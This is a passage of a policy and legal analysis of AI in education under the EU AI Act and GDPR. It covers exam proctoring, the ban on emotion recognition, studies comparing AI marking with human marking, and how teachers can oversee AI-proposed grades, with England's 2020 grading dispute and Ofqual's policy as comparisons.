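
### Marks that count and feedback that helps

The European Commission reads point 3(b) as covering only summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification. This includes intermediate grades that count towards the final one. AI tutors, exercises that adapt to the pupil and dashboards that show teachers how a class is progressing would generally not be high-risk, because they are used for formative assessment, the continuous feedback that helps a student to improve.

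The Act's wording seems broader than the Commission's reading. Point 3(b) covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", and a program that gives a pupil easier exercises because of her last answers appears to do that. A court might well read the words more literally than the Commission does. The Commission's reading is practical, since one overly easy exercise does little harm and the high-risk duties would be a heavy burden for the maker of a vocabulary trainer. But a program that gives one pupil easier material for two years could hold her back as much as a placement test.

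The Commission classes an AI learning assistant as high-risk if teachers use its reports to inform final grades, even though the software may be identical to a tutor that is exempt from the duties for high-risk systems. Suppose an AI maths tutor sets exercises, explains mistakes and sends the teacher a report on each pupil after every unit, all for formative purposes. If the teacher later can't decide between two final grades for a pupil and chooses the lower one after consulting the reports, she has used them to inform a final grade.

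The provider could keep the tutor off the list by consistently stating that the reports are not for grading. But a teacher who uses them for grading anyway could make her school the provider without knowing it. Banning teachers from opening the reports in June would not help much either, because a teacher who has read eight times that a pupil is weak in algebra will probably remember it. The school could show the reports only to pupils, or have a colleague who hasn't seen them mark the final exam. Pupils need to know which arrangement applies, because a pupil who suspects that her mistakes count has a reason to avoid difficult exercises.

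### Software that watches exams

Point 3(d) covers software that monitors exams in a hall or at home, either live or from a recording. The best-known European dispute about such software began in July 2022, when Robin Pocornie, a student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The university had used a program called Proctorio for exams at home during the pandemic. Pocornie, who is Black, said it repeatedly failed to find her face and that she had to sit her exams with a lamp shining on her.

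In December 2022 the institute found enough evidence to presume discrimination, so the university had to prove that there had been none. In October 2023 the institute concluded that the university had proved this. It accepted the university's evidence that Pocornie had no more trouble with the software than other students, but found that the university should have handled her complaint more carefully.

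The case does not show that the software discriminated against her, but a student can prove little alone, because only the university and its supplier could compare her exams with everyone else's. If a student complains late, the university may also have already deleted the logs.

The European Commission would exempt software that checks test-takers' identity, even by facial recognition, because a human proctor decides whether the student may continue. This is a weak reason if the software works badly for some faces, because a student who has to wait ten minutes for the proctor is at a disadvantage even if she is then allowed to continue.

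Another exemption is harder to defend. In the Commission's example, a proctor notices that a student keeps looking away from the screen and asks an AI system to confirm or deny his suspicion that she is cheating. The system analyses her typing and mouse movements and reports that her behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission says the system is exempt because it merely improves the result of a completed human activity. But a proctor who only suspects cheating has just begun his inquiry, and the system adds evidence that he never saw. Judging from someone's typing whether she probably cheated also looks like profiling, which would rule out any exemption.

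The case for the exemption is that the tool might clear a student who is already under suspicion, and that the proctor still decides whether to investigate. But the proctor is also likely to be convinced by a report that agrees with him. The same software would have been high-risk if it had watched every student from the start, yet the accused student needs just as much protection from a wrong report in either case.

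Plagiarism checks on homework and essays fall outside point 3(d) because nobody monitors students while they work. The consequences can be as serious as for cheating in an exam, since a university may expel a student for cheating on a dissertation. The Commission's example is software that compares an essay with existing texts. A teacher can at least check its results by reading the essay alongside the matching text, but a detector that estimates whether AI wrote the essay gives the teacher no text to compare. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, 50 out of 5,000 honest students will be accused.

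In April 2026, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, advised exam boards to treat technological tools as sources of evidence, not as the sole basis for a decision, because they produce false accusations and false reassurance, as Digital Watch's *England's Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications* reports. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for EU students. They would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which would apply only if no person had meaningfully considered the accusation.

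### The ban on emotion recognition

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in educational institutions and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and human oversight does not make a banned system lawful. In *Artificial Intelligence in Education (AIED)*, a legal analysis of AI in universities, Colonna (2025) attributes the ban to concerns about doubtful science, cultural bias, and threats to privacy, dignity and freedom of thought. She expects the ban to cover systems that assess students' attention or interest, and those that evaluate applicants' emotions during admissions tests.

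The ban concerns inferences from biometric data such as facial expressions, voice or body language, so it doesn't cover software that infers from a pupil's written messages that she is unhappy. Colonna's examples of the exceptions are support for autistic students and better access for blind or deaf learners. The European Commission notes that a system not prohibited by the ban may still be high-risk.

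Exam monitoring can come close to breaching the EU's ban on inferring students' emotions. Software that tracks a student's eyes to see whether she is reading from a second screen infers no emotion unless it also treats signs of nervousness as evidence of cheating. A ban makes more sense here than human oversight because a teacher who receives the message "bored, 80%" has no document to check it against, and if she asks the pupil instead, she doesn't need the software.

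### How AI marks compare with human marks

Human markers are a less reliable standard than students might hope. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites older British research on psychology degrees, in which correlations between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 in compulsory courses. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of marks rise and fall together perfectly. At 0.47, markers often disagree about which of two students did better.

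In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) studied a computer vision exam that 570 students took at a Saudi university's AI academy. Two people marked each exam independently, and their totals differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average. Across the ten pairs of markers, the average difference ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points, so a student's mark depended partly on who graded the exam.

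The best AI model was only 1.64 points away from the average of the two human marks. This comparison favours the AI, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their errors. So Habibullah and colleagues also tested whether the AI agreed with each human marker more closely than the other human did. Of the six best combinations of model and instructions, three did better than a human marker on this test and three did about as well.

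Small changes to the instructions could ruin these results. When the researchers told the AI to be harsh, to give the minimum defensible score and never to award partial credit for work that didn't run, 14 of 17 openly available models became far less accurate. Three gave nearly everyone zero. On a second exam, the same instructions made seven models more accurate because those models had been too generous before. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, found that telling the AI to award partial credit liberally reduced errors in every family of models they tried. One sentence in the instructions can change every mark in the course, but a teacher who checks individual marks may never see those instructions.

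Corsi and colleagues tested whether AI marking that works well at one university also works well at others. They had three leading models from early 2026 mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. No model was best at all three universities. At Cambridge, the best model's ranking of students had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking, well within the range for two human markers. At the other two universities, agreement was lower, towards the bottom of that range or below it.

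All three models pulled marks towards the middle, marking weak work too high and strong work too low. Combining them did not fix this, because they made the same mistake. A university therefore can't treat a second AI as an independent second marker. The models also rewarded language features such as vocabulary and sentence structure more than human markers did.

The models in this study were given no examples of marked work, which may have limited their performance. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small models on about 3,900 human-marked examples from their two exams, and all five then marked those exams at least as well as a human marker. Both studies support testing the AI on a university's own past exams before relying on it.

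A high correlation isn't enough for this test. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models marked 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already marked. Claude Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, 0.74, but were on average 41 points out of 100 lower. GPT-6 Sol's were 48 points lower. The models had no report on whether the students' code ran, which may explain part of the gap. A gap this large is at least easy to notice and correct.

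Smaller shifts are more dangerous in practice because the marks look plausible. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between AI and human marks on 20 handwritten exams, but the AI's marks were on average 0.68 higher out of 20. Individual scores could differ by about two marks, enough to move a student near a boundary into another grade.

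How an AI works through an exam can also affect its grades. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), students took exams by chatting with an AI, which marked their answers during the chat. When another AI graded 40 of the complete transcripts, it gave the same grade only 35% of the time, though 80% of its grades were within one level of the original. The researchers attributed the difference to reading the whole transcript at once, not to the change of model. Two people who marked ten of the transcripts also disagreed, and one was clearly more lenient.

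Other studies report better results. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), AI scored Estonian school-leaving essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports AI marks close to human marks on four mathematics exams. There were few large disagreements, and the researchers traced several of them to clerical errors by the human grader, such as a wrong click.

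Human inconsistency is a good reason to use AI somewhere in marking, but a weaker reason to let it mark alone. If 40 teachers mark an exam, each teacher's quirks affect only the students they mark, while a fault in the AI affects everyone. Consistent marking helps a student only if the AI marks work like hers correctly.

Most of these studies compare two finished sets of marks, so they provide little evidence on what a teacher does when she sees a proposed mark before reading the essay. The experiments with doctors and recruiters suggest that the proposed mark will influence her, particularly in close cases, which make up most of marking.

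### Five thousand exams

Suppose that, after the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, a public university in the EU buys software that proposes marks out of 100 for 5,000 final exams. The pass mark is 50. Forty teachers each review 125 exams and confirm or change the proposed marks. The software is high-risk because it evaluates work that counts towards a final grade.

The provider must design the software so that people can oversee it, and must explain its weaknesses in the instructions for use. Like most providers of AI for education, it may assess its own compliance. Colonna notes that an outside body must take part only when biometric data are involved. An honest provider would disclose any tendency to give marks too close to the middle of the scale, and would warn the university to test the software again if the university rewords the marking instructions.

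As a public body, the university must assess the AI system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. It must also appoint suitable overseers and tell students that it uses AI. Teachers get their own duties from their employer, which must give them time to carry them out.

The times in the table are based on the assumption that a teacher needs 15 minutes to mark an exam without AI. All the figures are illustrative.

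| What the teacher does | Time per exam | All 5,000 exams | Each teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks "confirm" | 10 seconds | 14 hours | 21 minutes |
| Skims the exam and the AI's reasons | 3 minutes | 250 hours | 6 hours |
| Reads the exam and checks the mark against the criteria | 10 minutes | 833 hours | 21 hours |
| Marks without AI | 15 minutes | 1,250 hours | 31 hours |
| Marks first, then compares with the AI | 17 minutes | 1,417 hours | 35 hours |

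A real check therefore saves about a third of the work, and less if the AI's reasons are long or badly written. Colonna thinks that checking automated marks may take as long as marking by hand, while teachers lose the insight into their students' learning that marking gives them. If the university promised its finance department a saving of 90%, it has not left enough time for anyone to read the exams.

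A teacher who reviews an AI's exam marks needs a rule for when to change them. She might have given 55 where the AI gives 60, but two teachers often differ by that much. If she changes every such mark, she may replace the AI's inconsistency with her own. The university could ask her to change a mark only if she can name the criterion the AI misapplied, and to send exams with larger disagreements to a colleague who sees neither mark.

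It could also have teachers read only some exams. Suppose they check the 1,500 whose proposed marks are nearest a grade boundary, at ten minutes each, and mark a random 350 of the rest without seeing the AI's marks. That takes about 340 hours, just over a quarter of the original time. The random sample is essential because an AI that marks too close to the middle may give 56 to an exam that deserves 45, and 56 is too far above the pass mark for the boundary check to catch it. The AI's confidence ratings may not help, since Corsi and colleagues found their models' ratings uninformative.

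This plan may well produce fairer marks than 5,000 hurried confirmations. The AI Act does not rule it out, but the GDPR is an obstacle. No teacher has looked at 3,150 of the exams, so those marks are solely automated decisions, and confirming all 5,000 with a click would not change that. Where the marks have significant effects, the university needs an exception under Article 22, which for a public university would probably have to come from national law.

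Suppose Elif gets 48 on her final exam and fails. If this sets her back a year, it probably counts as a significant effect, whereas getting 66 instead of 68 probably doesn't. She can ask for a copy of her answers and the comments on them, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2017, in *Nowak* (C-434/16), that both are a candidate's personal data. The AI's reasons for her mark are presumably her personal data too. She can't use the right to have data corrected to improve her answers, but she could use it if the university had attached another student's pages to her exam.

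Like Marta with her loan, Elif can ask for an explanation whether or not a teacher really marked the exam. EU law entitles her to a human review only if the mark was solely automated, and even then a national law that authorises automated marking may provide other safeguards instead. For a second marking, she would normally use the university's own appeal rules, and the university should give the exam to someone who hasn't seen the mark of 48.

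### England's algorithm and its exam regulator

England had its own dispute over automated grades in 2020, when the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted a grade for every student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger groups, Ofqual's model made little use of the teachers' grades. It calculated how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from the school's results in earlier years and the students' previous attainment, and assigned those grades in rank order. In small groups the teachers' grades counted for more, which tended to help private schools.

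When A-level results came out on 13 August, 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. A brilliant student at a school with a poor record could do little to avoid a lowered grade, because the model's only information about her work was her rank. After four days of protest, Ofqual and the government gave every student the teachers' grade if it was higher.

People were closely involved in this system, since it depended on teachers' rankings. But nobody could review and change an individual result before it took effect, and students could not appeal against their rank. Restoring teachers' grades created a different problem, a rise in top grades that the model had been meant to prevent. About 38% of A-level entries received one of the top two grades, compared with about a quarter the year before.

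The model was probably not AI in the sense of the EU's AI Act, because people had written its rules. In its AI policy, Ofqual (2024) warns against confusing exam boards' statistical methods with AI. Ofqual does not allow AI as the sole marker of students' work and considers it unlikely that AI alone could lawfully supervise a remote exam. The rule on marking follows partly from the definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. Ofqual updated the policy in July 2026 but kept its approach, according to *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children.

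The rule does not specify how much the person has to do. Williamson (2026) states in *Principles of AI use in marking*, an Ofqual working paper, that AI would not comply as the "sole or primary marker". The university's arrangement, in which AI marks first and teachers confirm, would therefore probably be unlawful for A-levels. Williamson also acknowledges that it is difficult to add human review without losing the time that AI saves, and says that how much human involvement is enough remains an unresolved question for regulators.

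Williamson does not consider agreement with human marks sufficient, because an AI could give similar marks while rewarding the wrong things. Corsi and colleagues' finding on language offers some support for this concern. Williamson wants evidence for each qualification and each group of students, with more evidence required when the AI has more influence on the result. She sees promise in using AI to check human marking.

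Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told members of Parliament in January 2026 that AI was not yet ready to mark GCSEs and A-levels, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). He was concerned about appeals as well as accuracy. He said students should be able to ask why they got a mark, and that the present system of second human reviews would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had marked first, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). It isn't obvious why, since a person could mark the exam afresh, as Elif's university should, though exam boards would have to keep enough trained markers for the busy weeks after results day.

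The industry is more optimistic. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that human markers get tired and drift from the standard, and that exam boards have always needed second markers and statistical checks. It describes a project in which AI agreed with carefully checked marks on more than 91% of answers and passed those it was less confident about to people. This design is sensible if the confidence measure works. The association represents companies that sell such systems as well as the bodies that buy them, and it gives no figures on how serious the disagreements were.

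Using AI to check human marks seems the best option for now when the stakes are high. Teachers mark first, and the AI then flags exams where its mark is very different from theirs, including those where someone clicked the wrong box. The AI can't influence the first mark, and students still have a human marker who can explain their result. This costs more than ordinary marking, so it won't appeal to a university that wants AI mainly to save money. The software would probably still be high-risk under the EU's rules, because it evaluates each student's work.

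### What teachers and students control

The university is the deployer, but the work of oversight usually falls to teachers. Colonna argues that teachers become the institution's agents in practice and need skills that many of them lack, on top of their other work. If the AI system's marks turn out to be biased, the teacher who confirmed them is likely to take the blame. Colonna compares the teacher's position to what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

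There is also a conflict of principle, because EU education policy treats teachers as professionals who use their own judgement, whereas under the AI Act, overseers monitor a system according to its provider's instructions. Colonna gives the example of software that recommends remedial maths to a student whose results have dipped, without accounting for his illness. His teacher would know about the illness, which is a strong argument for leaving placement to her. The argument is weaker for marking exams, where many universities hide students' names because what a marker knows about a student can distort the mark.

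Over time, the AI may also change what teachers consider a good essay. Colonna describes a loop in which teachers oversee systems that are shaping how they teach and assess. A teacher who has learned what a mark of 65 means from thousands of AI marks is a poor check on the AI, even if she reads every word. Having teachers mark a share of exams without AI each year would slow this change and give the university fresh marks to test the software against.

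A teacher might prefer not to use the software at all. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects academic freedom, which Colonna takes to include some choice over teaching methods and tools. Article 14 of the AI Act lets a teacher who oversees grading disregard a particular mark, but the Act gives her no say in whether the university buys the system. Colonna proposes codes of conduct for education that teachers and students help write. Some of Colonna's objections are more about universities that skimp on support than about the law, since Article 26 already requires them to support overseers. But a code could state how many exams a teacher may reasonably check in a day, which the Act does not.

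In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), teachers reported that students questioned whether an AI grader's assessments were clear and fair, and wanted a teacher to confirm or revise them. Many of the teachers welcomed this role. The study relies on what teachers said, so it can't show whether they corrected the right things. But it suggests that students can help find errors if they see the reasons for a mark while there is still time to change it.

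Students may also learn to write for the AI marker. If it rewards sophisticated vocabulary more than a teacher would, an ambitious student has good reason to use more, whether or not it improves her argument. A university could test for this before the exam by having the software mark some elegant essays with little substance and some clumsy ones with good arguments. If the elegant essays score higher, the university should tell students only after it has fixed the problem or gone back to human markers.
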